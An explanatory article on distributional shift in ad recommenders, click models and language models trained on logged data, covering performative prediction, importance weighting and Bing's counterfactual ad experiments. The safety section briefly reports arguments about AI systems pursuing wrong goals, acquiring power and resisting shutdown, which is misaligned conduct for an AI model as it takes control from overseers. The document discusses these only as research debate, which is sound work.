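# Distributional shift in recommender and text-generation systems trained on logged data

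## What a log records and what deployment changes

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show a person, such as an ad, a video or a news story, and a text generator is software that writes. Engineers train recommenders on past clicks and text generators on existing text, then deploy them in conditions that those records only partly describe. Users react to the system, the world changes, and the system makes choices that nobody made while the data was being collected. Distributional shift is any difference between the probability distribution of the training data and the distribution the system encounters in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a catalogue of ways in which AI might cause catastrophe, expresses this as P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y), where x is the input and y is the outcome that the system has to predict.

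A website with a single ad slot might use a click model to estimate how likely each visitor is to click each available ad, then show the ad with the highest estimate. (Real platforms also factor in advertisers' bids.) The model learns to make these estimates from a log, a stored record of past inputs, what the system showed, and what followed. In the notation of *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a study of ad ranking at Meta, each log entry contains a context x (the user's features), an action a (the ad shown), and a reward r (here 1 for a click and 0 for none). A policy is the rule that picks an action for a given context, written π(a | x) when it gives each action a probability. The logging policy, π₀, is the one that was running when the log was recorded, and the target policy, π₁, is the one engineers now want to evaluate, train or launch.

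A language model fits the same scheme, though less obviously. Its log is a large body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model receives the text so far, called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, the system samples a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the prefix, and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) and so on. The prefix is the context, the next token is the action, and the logging policy is, in effect, everyone who wrote the text.

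### One outcome per entry

An entry in a click log gives a learner less information than a labelled photograph. If the photograph's label is "cat", then "dog" and "lorry" are wrong, so the learner can score any answer. A log entry might record that a visitor saw an ad for shoes and did not click, but it does not record how the same visitor would have responded to the other hundred ads in stock. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, use the standard name for this, bandit feedback, which comes from the gambler who learns the payout only of the slot machine he plays. They describe such data as biased, because the choices that the old system favoured are over-represented, and incomplete, because outcomes for the other choices are missing.

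Swaminathan and Joachims point out that if the logging policy never makes certain choices, it is easy to construct cases in which learning from the log stays suboptimal however long the log grows. Companies also have a strong financial incentive to show what already works, which narrows the log. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas and Persson (2026) write that a logging policy that concentrates on high-reward choices gives less noisy estimates but may miss the choices that a new policy would make. In a large ad platform, several ranking models, auctions, filters and business rules together determine which ad appears, as Malmir and colleagues describe. The production policies also change over time, so the log records a shifting mixture of policies, usually without the probability of each choice.

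Text corpora have the same gap. Each passage shows only one continuation of its prefix, the one somebody wrote. A base model, which is trained only to predict the next token, might respond to a question about the capital of France by asking for the capitals of Germany, Italy and the UK. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives this example and explains that runs of such questions are likely to occur in the training text. The response is a good guess about how a document continues, but the corpus doesn't record what a person typing that question wants.

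Engineers normally test a model by training it on part of the log and measuring its error on the rest. This detects a model that has merely memorised its training entries. But the held-out entries come from the same users, months and logging policy, so a good score shows only that the average error is small when cases occur as often as they do in the log. Suppose a click model predicts a 10% click rate for a type of ad whose real rate is 2%, and such ads make up 1% of logged impressions (single showings of an ad). This mistake adds 0.08 percentage points to the average error on the held-out log, too little to be noticed. A policy that shows the highest-scoring ads will favour this type, and if these ads come to fill half the slots, the same mistake adds 4 points.

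A site owner cares about the value of the target policy, which is the average, over contexts, of the true expected reward for the ad that the new policy would pick. Malmir and colleagues stress that the usual accuracy measures do not estimate this value. A click model can fill in the missing outcomes, but it is trained on ads that π₀ chose and then used to evaluate ads that π₁ chooses. If its errors differ between candidate policies, a worse policy can receive the highest estimate. An A/B test, a live experiment that splits users at random between two versions, measures the value directly, but large ad systems can run only a limited number of these tests. An alternative that needs no live experiment is to give each logged outcome an importance weight, the probability of that choice under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy.

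*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls the assumption behind held-out testing an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which a system need only perform well if the training and test distributions are identical. The paper adds that this condition is rare in practice and hard to check.

### Which probabilities moved

Covariate shift changes how often each input occurs but not the outcome for a given input: P_log(x) ≠ P_use(x), but P_log(y | x) = P_use(y | x). Concept drift changes the outcome for a given input: P_log(y | x) ≠ P_use(y | x). Policy-induced shift is caused by the deployed system's own choices. In the ad log, the formula for one entry is P(x) · π₀(a | x) · P(r | x, a). Launching the new policy replaces π₀ with π₁, which changes the mix of impressions even if the visitors stay the same.

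Suppose the site has two groups of users. Group A clicks on 2% of the ads it receives and group B on 6%. In the log, 80% of impressions went to A and 20% to B, so the overall click rate was 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%. The click model receives the user's group as an input and has learned both rates correctly. It keeps predicting those same rates under each of the changes in the table.

| Situation | Impressions, A/B | Real rate, A | Real rate, B | Real overall rate | Model's average forecast |
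|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log | 80/20 | 2% | 6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Mix changes, rates hold | 50/50 | 2% | 6% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Rate of A rises, mix holds | 80/20 | 3.5% | 6% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Mix and both rates change | 50/50 | 4% | 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| More ads for B, and B tires of them | 50/50 | 2% | 4% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

When only the mix changes, the click model's forecasts for each group remain as accurate as before, although the jump in the overall rate from 2.8% to 4% would alarm anyone watching a dashboard. When group A's rate rises to 3.5%, the overall rate also reaches 4%, but the model is now wrong about four impressions in five. Somebody who monitored only the inputs would miss this, because the split is still 80/20. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns in general terms that familiar-looking inputs do not guarantee familiar conditions for prediction. The case where both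 groups end up at 4% is worse, because the average forecast matches the average outcome while the model is wrong about both groups. A site that ranks by the model's scores would keep favouring B even though both groups now have the same click rate.

Whether a model stays accurate after deployment also depends on its inputs. Without the group label, the best prediction it can learn from the log is a 2.8% click rate for every visitor. When the groups become equally common, it predicts 28 clicks per thousand impressions, but the actual number is 40. No user's habits have changed, so this is covariate shift if the group is an input. If the group is left out, the click rate for a given input has changed, which is concept drift. The classification therefore depends on both the change in the world and the set of inputs, and an engineer who leaves out a relevant input can turn a harmless change into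 a harmful one.

This is a reason to be careful about assuming that P(y | x) stays fixed. Amodei and colleagues call the assumption very strong and untestable. They worry most that it is untestable, since a false assumption that nobody can test leads to silent failures. Their criticism concerns systems that receive few or no labels in use. It applies less to an ad system, because clicks keep arriving and a team can compare them with the forecasts. But it applies fully to ads that the site does not show, since those receive no clicks.

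The even split in the table need not come from new visitors. A ranker that gives extra slots to people with high predicted click rates would move impressions towards group B by itself. If B's rate holds at 6%, the overall forecast of 4% remains correct. If people in B tire of the extra ads and their rate sinks to 4%, the overall rate is 3%, and deploying the model has made its forecast wrong. Researchers call predictions that affect their own outcomes performative. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after a model with parameters θ is deployed. A model with the lowest possible error on the initial data may have a much higher error on D(θ). Their example is a navigation app that sends a concert crowd down the fastest road, which becomes congested and is no longer the fastest.

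Not every shift causes a failure. The model in the table performed just as well when group B's share of traffic rose from 20% to 50%, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is right that there is no general rule that a larger distance between distributions means more danger. The effect of a shift depends on which features changed and whether they influenced the system's behaviour.

### Training that ignores consequences

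Ordinary prediction training does not account for D(θ), because the records it uses already exist. If a language model assigns a bad probability to a token, the next line of the corpus does not change. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an online essay on language model training, calls this kind of training consequence-blind because the training data are causally independent of the model's outputs. The best prediction is therefore the most likely one, whatever effect making it might have.

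Training on a log lowers the average loss, a measure of prediction error, over a fixed distribution D. In deployment, the relevant quantity is the average loss over D(θ), the distribution of data that arises when a model with parameters θ is in use. A small change in θ affects this average both by changing the model's predictions on the same data and by changing the data. Training on a fixed log measures only the effect of the changed predictions.

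One commenter on the essay gave a small example. A model has to predict z₁ from an input and then z₂ from the input and z₁. In the training data, z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but depends on the input in a complicated way when z₁ is 1. If the model's own guess at z₁ determined what came next, guessing 0 more often would make z₂ easier to predict. But the training procedure supplies the true z₁ from the record, so extra guesses of 0 reduce accuracy on z₁ without making z₂ any easier. Training a text model on real prefixes in this way is called teacher forcing. It leads to exposure bias, because in use the model reads prefixes that contain its own output.

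A model trained to predict the next token can still learn to look ahead. Working out how the opponent will reply several moves later helps it predict the next move in the record of a chess game, and training rewards whatever improves prediction. The essay distinguishes looking ahead in order to predict, which next-token training encourages, from steering events so that they become easier to predict, which it does not encourage.

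The essay says this is probably good for safety, since a predictor indifferent to the effects of its predictions has no reason to gain power or resist being switched off in order to make better predictions. But it heavily qualifies this claim. A model that faithfully imitates people will also imitate ambitious people. A training goal that ignores the effects of predictions does not guarantee a model that ignores them. The independence also no longer holds once the corpus includes text that language models wrote or influenced, and the essay does not settle what effects this has.

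Once the site retrains on clicks from its own ads, the ad system's training data are no longer independent of its model. Each training run treats its data as given, although the previous model helped to produce them. A deployed system's outputs affect its surroundings but cannot change the contents of an old log. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) illustrates this with a lender that charges higher interest to people its model marks as likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Some of them would have repaid under a model that offered more low-interest loans. The link between features and repayment in the lender's log therefore depends partly on the model that was running at the time.

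*Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper that gave the field its name, describes the usual response as retraining often on new data. Its everyday examples include recommendations that shape preferences, so the practice matters for systems that alter their users. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that, under suitable smoothness conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, meaning that no other model does better on the data the stable model induces. But another model might induce different data and have a lower error on those, and a team that only retrains on the latest log may never find it.

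### Distributional shift as a safety problem

The subject entered the AI safety literature largely through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and colleagues included robustness to distributional shift among five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor system design. They classed it with cases where the designer has the right objective but the system decides badly because its training data were insufficient or poorly chosen. Their examples were a speech recogniser that was trained on clean recordings and makes confident errors on noisy ones, and a cleaning robot that brings harsh factory-floor chemicals into an office. They wanted a system under shift to perform well often and to detect when it was performing badly. The confidence worried them as much as the errors, because a confident mistake doesn't get flagged for a human to check.

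Later work tries to specify which shifts lead to which harms. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sorts shifts by cause and matches each cause with a safety issue, either because methods for one help with the other or because their definitions can be converted into each other. It would class the change from an 80/20 to a 50/50 mix as group selection bias, which it connects to fairness between groups. Suppose the click model predicted a 3% click rate for group B when the true rate was 6%. On the log, that error averages only 0.6 percentage points per impression because B is a fifth of the data, so training does little to remove it. With an even mix, the average rises to 1.5 points, although the forecasts for group B were just as wrong before the change. The scheme is useful for this sort of diagnosis, but its definitions compare a source domain with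 a target domain, and an ad ranker or chatbot partly creates its own target domain.

How much any of this matters for more powerful AI is in dispute. Leon Lang (2022), in *Distribution Shifts and The Importance of AI Safety*, argued that failures under shift are alignment failures, in which a system's actions do not match the goal its designers gave it. A trained system may appear to pursue that goal only because of a superficial correlation that holds only on the training data. One of Lang's examples is a language model that learned what counts as polite in one online community and comes across as rude in another. People can normally recover from such failures by noticing them and correcting the system through trial and error. Lang was concerned about machines that can do every job better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines would act with less supervision and speed up innovation,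 so the world would drift further and faster from their training data, and no known method could find all the resulting failures in advance. Lang thought humanity might then lose the ability to steer its own future and, in the worst case, everything it finds valuable.

A commenter objected that this describes a large accident but does not explain why trial and error should stop working, since people who can still see that something is wrong can give more feedback. The commenter thought an argument for catastrophe would have to involve systems that pursue wrong goals and would try to avoid being stopped. It would have to draw on ideas such as instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals all give an agent reasons to acquire power and avoid being shut down.

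Lang largely agreed. The argument rested on an unstated assumption that training ends when deployment begins, but training may continue. In that case, the argument would need either the stronger premises the commenter asked for or a demonstration that the training signal could not keep pace with events. Lang had tried to keep the possibility of a lagging signal out of the essay, regarding it as a failure of outer alignment, the problem of giving a system the right goal.

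The objection seems correct but incomplete. Ad rankers and chatbots do get corrected by trial and error, often daily, but this only works for errors that somebody can see. An ad that the site never shows draws no complaints and leaves no entry in the log, so a model that is wrong about it can stay wrong however many times it is retrained. Each trial also takes place on real users, who can be harmed by the errors.

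## Bing's ad placement: estimating a change from old clicks

Bottou, Peters and colleagues developed a way to estimate a change's effect from past clicks and tried it on Bing, Microsoft's search engine (*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, 2013). An A/B test on Bing needed a finished version of the change and typically took a couple of months. It also could not cleanly split advertisers into separate groups, as it did users, because several advertisers compete in each auction.

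### How an ad wins its position

An advertiser submits an ad, some keywords and a bid b, the most they will pay for a click. When someone enters a matching query, the engine runs an auction among the eligible ads. A click model uses the query and other context to estimate q, the probability that the user would click an ad in a given position. The engine multiplies q by b to get a rank-score and picks the layout with the highest total score. Each position also has a reserve, the minimum score an ad needs to appear there. Users are more likely to notice ads in the mainline, Bing's term for the space above the search results, than ads in the sidebar. For each click, the advertiser pays the smallest bid that would have left the layout unchanged.

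Suppose an advertiser bids $2 and the click model estimates a 5% chance of a click, giving a rank-score of 0.10. If the mainline reserve is 0.08, the ad can appear in the mainline. If a new click model lowers the estimate to 3.5%, the score falls to 0.07 and the ad drops to the sidebar, even though the ad, bid and searcher are the same. The estimates therefore affect which ads users notice and which clicks enter the next log.

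### Clicks on the second ad

Bing's click model estimated each ad's chance of being clicked without using information about the other ads on the page. Bottou and colleagues asked whether the estimate for the second mainline ad should also depend on the estimate for the top one. They took three hours of data from a slice of Bing's traffic and kept the pages with at least two mainline ads. From these they drew 2,000 pages on which the top ad's estimate was below 15% and 2,000 on which it was 15% or more. Then they counted clicks on the second ad in each group.

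| Top ad's estimate | Clicks on second ad, all pages | Where second ad's own estimate was low | Where second ad's own estimate was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% (124 of 2,000) | 5.1% (92 of 1,823) | 18.1% (32 of 176) |
| High | 7.5% (149 of 2,000) | 4.8% (71 of 1,500) | 15.6% (78 of 500) |

Over all pages, users clicked the second ad more often when the top ad had a high estimate. Among pages with the same level of estimate for the second ad, they clicked it less often when the top ad's estimate was high. The results differ because the second ad had a high estimate on 25% of the pages where the top ad's estimate was high, but on only 9% of the pages where the top ad's estimate was low. If both groups had the same mix of second-ad estimates as the 4,000 pages together, the second ad's click rate would be about 7.3% when the top ad's estimate was low and 6.6% when it was high.

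Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Bottou and colleagues compare it with a well-known medical example, in which open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of patients and a less invasive treatment in 83%. But surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive treatment mostly to patients with small stones, who were easier to cure. Stone size was a confounder, meaning that it affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If a hospital had switched everyone to the less invasive treatment because of its better overall record, that treatment's success rate would have fallen, because more patients with large stones would have received it.

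The likely confounder in the ad log is the user's intention. People searching for something to buy tend to click more ads in every position, and their queries also lead the click model to give higher estimates. A high estimate for the top ad is therefore a sign of a commercial search, on which the second ad would do well anyway. Splitting the pages by the second ad's estimate removes much of this influence, since that estimate also depends on the query. After the split, users click the second ad less often when the top ad's estimate is higher, which might mean that a strong top ad draws clicks away from the ad below it.

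Bottou and colleagues make clear that this reading needs further assumptions. Intention has to affect the two estimates about equally, and no other causal path can connect the estimates to the clicks. An unknown confounder could reverse the conclusion again. Nobody records a searcher's intention, whereas doctors can measure the size of a kidney stone. The counts are also small, so the overall gap is about 1.6 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), and the gap within each level is less than one standard error. The table illustrates how a log can mislead engineers, but it is weak evidence about how ads affect each other.

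If the negative effect is real, the new click model would be more accurate because it would lower its estimates for second ads below strong top ads, mostly on commercial searches. But some of those ads would then miss the mainline reserve and move to the sidebar, where they would receive fewer clicks, so Bing would probably lose clicks and money by adopting the better model. Engineers could lower the reserves to compensate, but they could not predict the resulting performance from this table.

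### Replaying a log and reweighting it

For some systems, engineers can answer such questions by replaying old data. To evaluate a new image classifier, they run it on stored images with known labels and average the errors. This works because they know every step between the classifier's answer and its error score. Bottou and colleagues wrote out the steps for ads as a chain of equations. The user's intention leads to a query, the query determines the eligible ads and their bids, the click model scores the ads, the auction turns the scores into a page, and the user clicks or does not. Engineers know the middle of this chain because they built it, but they do not know how a user will respond to a page. Replaying old auctions with a new click model would therefore produce new pages but no clicks on them.

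Reweighting avoids this problem by using only clicks that real users made. On a site with one ad slot, launching the target policy π₁ changes only the middle factor of a log entry's probability, P(x) · π₀(a | x) · P(r | x, a). The value of π₁ is therefore

V(π₁) = Σ r · P(x) · π₁(a | x) · P(r | x, a).

Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a | x) gives

V(π₁) = Σ r · [π₁(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · P(x) · π₀(a | x) · P(r | x, a).

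The last three factors are again the probability of the entry in the log. The sum is therefore the expected value, over logged entries, of the reward times the ratio in brackets, and an average over the n actual entries estimates it:

V(π₁) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π₁(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ).

The ratio wᵢ is the importance weight. The two factors that describe the users, P(x) and P(r | x, a), are the same under both policies, so they cancel and we don't need to know them. The unchanged factors in Bing's longer chain cancel too. A new click model changes only the probability of the scores given the query and the ads, so the weight is the new probability of the logged scores divided by the old one.

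Suppose a site showed ad A with probability 0.9 and ad B with probability 0.1 on each of 1,000 page views. Its engineers want to know what would happen if they reversed these probabilities.

| Ad | Page views | Clicks | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 45 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/9 | 5 |
| B | 100 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 72 |

The weighted clicks add up to 77, so the estimated click rate of the new policy is 7.7%, against 5.3% in the log. The estimate depends heavily on the eight clicks on B. One more click on B would have added 0.9 percentage points, while one more on A would have added about 0.01. The standard error is about 2.5 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 3% to 13%, and the new policy could be worse than the old one. A common rule of thumb divides the number of entries by the mean squared weight, which is about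 8.1. By that rule, these 1,000 page views give about as much information as 123 collected under the new policy.

The calculation also relies on the site choosing randomly between A and B. If the site had shown B mainly to people with commercial queries, B's 8% click rate would partly reflect their intention, and weighting those clicks by nine would carry the error into the estimate. Random choice removes the influence of intention and of every other common cause, including unknown ones. The probabilities may still vary with the query, as long as the site records the probability it used for each page.

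*Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) supports the method with a test on a search engine. The test collected randomised data under one policy while a second policy ran live on other traffic. Reweighting the randomised data gave daily estimates for the second policy that closely matched its live results. A simpler calculation averaged clicks, without weights, over the pages where the logged choice happened to agree with the second policy. Its errors were much larger, because the two are more likely to agree on some pages than on others.

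### Overlap, clipping and two kinds of uncertainty

Reweighting cannot produce evidence about choices that the old policy never made. Suppose the site also has an ad C, which it never showed, and a new policy would split page views evenly between B and C. The weight for B is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the estimate is 8 × 5 / 1,000 = 4%, which counts only clicks on B. The estimate would be the same whether users would never click C or would click it half the time. To avoid this, the old policy must sometimes make every choice that the new policy would make, a condition known as overlap. The average weight should be close to 1, and a value far from 1 is a warning sign. Here it is 0.5, because the log covers only half of what the new policy would do.

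Overlap can also hold formally but be too small to be useful. If the old policy made a choice once in 10,000 pages and the new one would make it on every other page, each logged instance has a weight of 5,000, and a few chance clicks determine the result. Bottou and colleagues deal with this by clipping, which sets every weight that reaches a limit R to zero and so removes the poorly explored cases. They set R to the fifth-largest weight in the data, although they concede that the theory requires choosing R before looking at the data.

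Clipping makes the estimate too low, but the possible error has a known limit. Let Ȳ be the value that comes from the well-explored cases, and let W̄ be the average weight after clipping. W̄ is then the share of the new policy's page views for which the log has enough evidence. If the reward per page lies between 0 and M, the missing cases can add at most M for each page view they make up, so the true value V satisfies

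Ȳ ≤ V ≤ Ȳ + M(1 − W̄).

Bottou and colleagues report two confidence intervals. The outer interval covers the sampling error in Ȳ, which shrinks with more data of the same kind. The inner interval covers the gap between the two bounds above. This gap comes from too little exploration, so to close it the engineers have to randomise differently rather than collect more of the same data.

In the example with A and B, a limit of R = 10 leaves all the weights in place. W̄ is 1, the inner interval has almost no width, and nearly all the uncertainty is sampling error. With ten times as many page views, the standard error would fall from 2.5 points to about 0.8. A limit of R = 5 would discard every view of B. The clipped estimate would fall to 0.5%, W̄ would be 0.1, and with at most one click per page, the true rate could be anything from 0.5% to 90.5%. To narrow that range, the site would have to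 show B more often, because even a million more page views with the same split would hardly help.

### The reserve-price experiment

Bottou and colleagues tested the method by asking how Bing would have performed if its engineers had multiplied all the mainline reserves by a constant ρ, and if neither users nor advertisers had reacted. For each page in the experiment, the engine drew a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and multiplied the reserves by

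m = ρ · exp(−σ²/2 + σε).

They set ρ = 1 and σ = 0.3, so the multiplier averaged 1 and about 95% of the draws fell between 0.52 and 1.74. They collected 22 million search result pages this way over five weeks. They could then estimate the effect of a different average multiplier by weighting each page by the probability density of its m under the new distribution, divided by its density under the old one. For reserves 18% lower on average, a page that drew a multiplier of 0.5 gets a weight of about 3.4, and a page that drew 1.5 gets a weight of about 0.3.

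The team estimated the number of mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page over a range of reserves. The revenue estimates were noisier because a few very competitive queries command high prices. For all three measures, the inner intervals widened sharply once the hypothetical reserves fell outside the range that the random multipliers had covered. By the rule of thumb for weighted data, the 22 million pages are as informative as about 14 million collected directly for an 18% cut in reserves, but only about 100,000 for a 50% cut.

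Bing also lowered reserves by about 18% on a second group of pages, as large as the first, and the results closely matched the estimates. This is good evidence for the method, because the team compared its forecast with what users did on other pages during the same weeks. But an 18% cut is well inside the explored range, so the comparison does not test more extreme settings. The team also used a control group without random multipliers to measure the effect of randomisation. Randomisation slightly but significantly increased the number of mainline ads per page, while the differences in clicks and revenue were not statistically significant.

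An A/B test of a single reserve level would have measured only that level's effect. With the randomised log, the team could estimate the effects of many reserve levels, or of different reserves for different queries. Separate reserves make sense because a search for "car insurance" has far more advertising value than one for "common cause principle". The same log can also help engineers plan the next experiment, because they can use it to estimate what a larger or smaller σ would have cost them.

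The team used its knowledge of how the system works to get more precise estimates from the same pages. Users see only the ads, not the reserves or scores, and many different multipliers can lead to the same set of ads. For each logged page, the team worked out the range of multipliers that would have produced exactly those ads. It then weighted the page by the probability of that range under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. A page with no eligible ads, for instance, would have looked the same under any reserve, so it gets a weight of 1. This method narrowed the inner intervals considerably and extended the range of reserves that the team could estimate accurately. Revenue estimates need an extra step, because the price of a click depends on the scores as well as on which ads appear.

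Engineers can also combine replaying and reweighting. They replay the log with a click model to predict what the new policy would earn, then use reweighting to correct for the model's errors on the logged pages. The result is unbiased even when the predictions are poor, and better predictions reduce noise by leaving smaller errors for the large weights to magnify. Time of day adds noise too. At Bing, daily swings in clicks were much larger than the difference between two versions of the system. If both versions face the same swings, engineers can subtract a forecast based on the hour from each before comparing them.

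### When users and advertisers react

All these estimates depend on what Bottou and colleagues call the isolation assumption, that the outcome on one page view does not affect any other. They acknowledge that this is only approximately true. Users who see too many irrelevant ads can learn to ignore ads or switch to a competitor, and advertisers change their bids according to what they get for their money. Each page has a tiny effect, but a search engine serves thousands of pages a second, and the effects become measurable after a few weeks.

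The reserve experiment could not have detected such reactions. To match the isolation assumption, Bing assigned individual page views to the groups regardless of who was searching. The same person could get lower reserves on one page and normal ones on the next, so no set of users experienced the lower reserves consistently. The close match with the second group shows that the estimates were right about immediate responses, but it doesn't show whether a permanent cut would have driven people away.

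One remedy Bottou and colleagues suggest is to track, along with revenue, how relevant human judges find the ads and how much more clicks are worth to advertisers than they pay for them. When they later tuned the auction, they maximised the estimated value of the ads to advertisers instead of Bing's revenue, and limited the average number of mainline ads per page. They hoped this would avoid gains that came simply from raising prices or crowding the page.

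They also proposed a way to calculate how advertisers would respond to a small change. It assumes that the engine changes its settings slowly enough for advertisers to keep adjusting to the best bid they can find. Let V be the value of a click to one advertiser, and let Y(b) and Z(b) be the expected number of clicks and the expected cost at bid b. A rational advertiser maximises V · Y(b) − Z(b), so at the best bid

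V · dY/db = dZ/db.

If a slightly higher bid would bring an advertiser five more clicks and cost $10 more, a click must be worth about $2 to the advertiser. If it were worth more, the advertiser would already have raised the bid.

To estimate the two slopes, Bing would need random variation in the bids, but it cannot charge advertisers based on bids they did not make. Bottou and colleagues get around this by applying a random multiplier to the rank-score, which is the product of the bid and the click estimate. The multiplier has the same effect on the page whichever of the two it applies to, so the engine can calculate prices as if it had changed the click estimate, while the analysts treat the data as if it had changed the bid.

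Once they have an estimate of V for each active advertiser, they can work out how each bid would move after a small change dθ in a setting θ. The total change in expected clicks, or in any other average of interest, is

dY = (∂Y/∂θ + Σₐ Ξₐ · ∂Y/∂bₐ) dθ,

where Ξₐ is the rate at which advertiser a's bid moves with θ. The first term is the direct effect, which the isolation assumption covers. The sum adds the effects of the changed bids.

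This answer applies only to small changes and to advertisers whose ads appear often enough to provide data. It leaves out companies that might start bidding after the change, and it gives only a lower limit on V for advertisers who bid extremely high to capture every opportunity. Advertisers who cannot find a profitable bid may react in ways that the equations do not predict. Users' reactions would need separate experiments, and the team wrote that it had not yet fully carried out this programme. Still, the approach estimates how advertisers react, which most offline evaluations do not attempt.

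### Click models under a new ranking

Engineers who cannot randomise may still try to replay the log, using a click model to simulate users. Bottou and colleagues considered this when they tuned an exponent that reduces the influence of click estimates on the ranking. They instead used four weeks of randomised data, about 12 million pages, because the exponent exists to account for uncertainty in the click estimates, and it seemed unwise to choose it by trusting those same estimates. Choosing settings by a reweighted estimate is a simple form of training a policy with importance weights, which YouTube later did on a much larger scale.

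Deffayet, Renders and de Rijke (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Click Models to Policy Distributional Shift*, tested what happens when a click model has to predict clicks on rankings from a new policy. Search engines use such models to separate a document's appeal from the effect of its position. The position-based model, one of the simplest, assumes that

P(click) = P(user examines this rank) × P(document attracts a click once examined).

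If a model separates the two factors correctly, it can predict how a document that always appeared in eighth place would do in first place. Researchers usually test click models by measuring perplexity on held-out clicks, where 1 means perfect prediction and 2 is no better than tossing a coin. They also usually compare the model's relevance scores with human ratings using nDCG, which reaches 1 when the most relevant documents come first.

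Deffayet and colleagues began with real logs from the search engines Yandex and Naver. On the Naver data, one of the crudest methods produced the best ranking. It counted how often the engine had shown each document, weighted by position, and ignored clicks. Its nDCG for the top result was 0.79, while no proper click model got above 0.70. They attribute this to Naver's ranking already being good, so that the documents it showed most were usually the relevant ones. A method that copies the old policy's ranking will then score well without correcting for position.

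They checked this in a simulation, where they knew the true click probabilities. The simulated users sometimes read the results from top to bottom, sometimes from bottom to top, and occasionally clicked without looking. They trained the click models on clicks collected under a policy that tended to put the most relevant documents first, then tested the models' predictions with the same ten documents ranked from least to most relevant.

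| Click model | Perplexity on the log's ranking | nDCG (top three) | Perplexity on the reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate of each document | 1.303 | 0.85 | 1.349 |
| Position-based | 1.304 | 0.75 | 1.303 |
| User browsing (also uses the last click) | 1.295 | 0.77 | 1.295 |
| Neural click model | 1.295 | 0.67 | 1.307 |
| True probabilities | 1.267 | 1.00 | 1.261 |

The two standard tests did not predict how well the click models would perform on the reversed ranking. A simple record of each document's click rate did slightly better than the position-based model on both standard tests, but far worse on the reversed ranking. Its perplexity rose from 0.036 to 0.087 above the best possible value, while the position-based model's rose only from 0.037 to 0.042 above it. The user browsing model and the neural model were almost equal on the log, but the neural model's performance fell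 more when the ranking changed.

The errors matter more when engineers use a click model to choose a ranking. Deffayet and colleagues had each model score 40,320 possible orderings of the ten documents and selected the one with the most predicted clicks. The orderings selected with the simpler models often earned more simulated clicks than sorting the documents by relevance, but those selected with the more flexible neural models sometimes earned fewer. A flexible model is likely to overrate at least one of the thousands of orderings by a wide margin, and a search for the highest score will tend to find it, a problem statisticians call the optimiser's curse. One neural model had predicted clicks well under a new policy but still had this problem when used to select an ordering.

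These results come from simulated users and from models without information such as device type or search history, so the models' relative performance may differ elsewhere. The counterexamples still show that good results on the usual tests do not guarantee good predictions for a new ranking. *CLAX* (2025), which presents a software library for click models, reports that these tests remain typical.

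In *An Offline Metric for the Debiasedness of Click Models*, Deffayet, Hager and colleagues (2023) proposed detecting the problem by measuring how much information a click model's relevance scores carry about the old policy's ranking once the human ratings are known. A model that has fully corrected for the old policy should score zero. Combined with the usual tests, the metric helped them pick models that predicted clicks well on unseen rankings, but it requires human ratings that agree with what users want.

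In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) studied a popular industrial design that adds a position score to a relevance score and converts the sum into a click probability. Other researchers had found that such models get worse as the policy that collected their clicks gets better. One reason is that the two scores can become impossible to separate. If a document only ever appears in first place, a position score of 1 and a relevance score of 0 predict the same clicks as a position score of 0 and a relevance score of 1. To separate the scores, engineers need some documents to appear in several positions, or similar documents to appear in different ones.

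When the data meet this condition and the model can represent users' behaviour correctly, the old policy has no effect on what the model learns from enough data. Hager and colleagues proved this and confirmed it in simulations. But if the model is wrong and its errors are related to where the old policy placed documents, a stronger old policy makes the bias worse. In one simulation, the old policy used 136 features of each document and the new model received only 100. The missing features affected both position and clicks, so they were confounders, like intention in the table of second ads. Weighting each entry by the inverse of the probability of its placement reduced the extra bias when the old policy randomised placements. The weighting had no effect when the old policy was deterministic, and it could not correct the model's own errors.

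Many production systems never randomise. For these, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) proposes relying on the randomness of users instead. The weight is the probability that a user clicks a given item under the new ranking, divided by the same probability under the old one. The old policy may always have put an item in the same place, as long as it gave each relevant item some chance of a click. But engineers have to estimate these probabilities, and errors can bias the result, so the method again depends on a model of users. The click model in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) also estimates its uncertainty about relevance and position, which might warn engineers when the log contains little information. There is no standard way yet to check such estimates.

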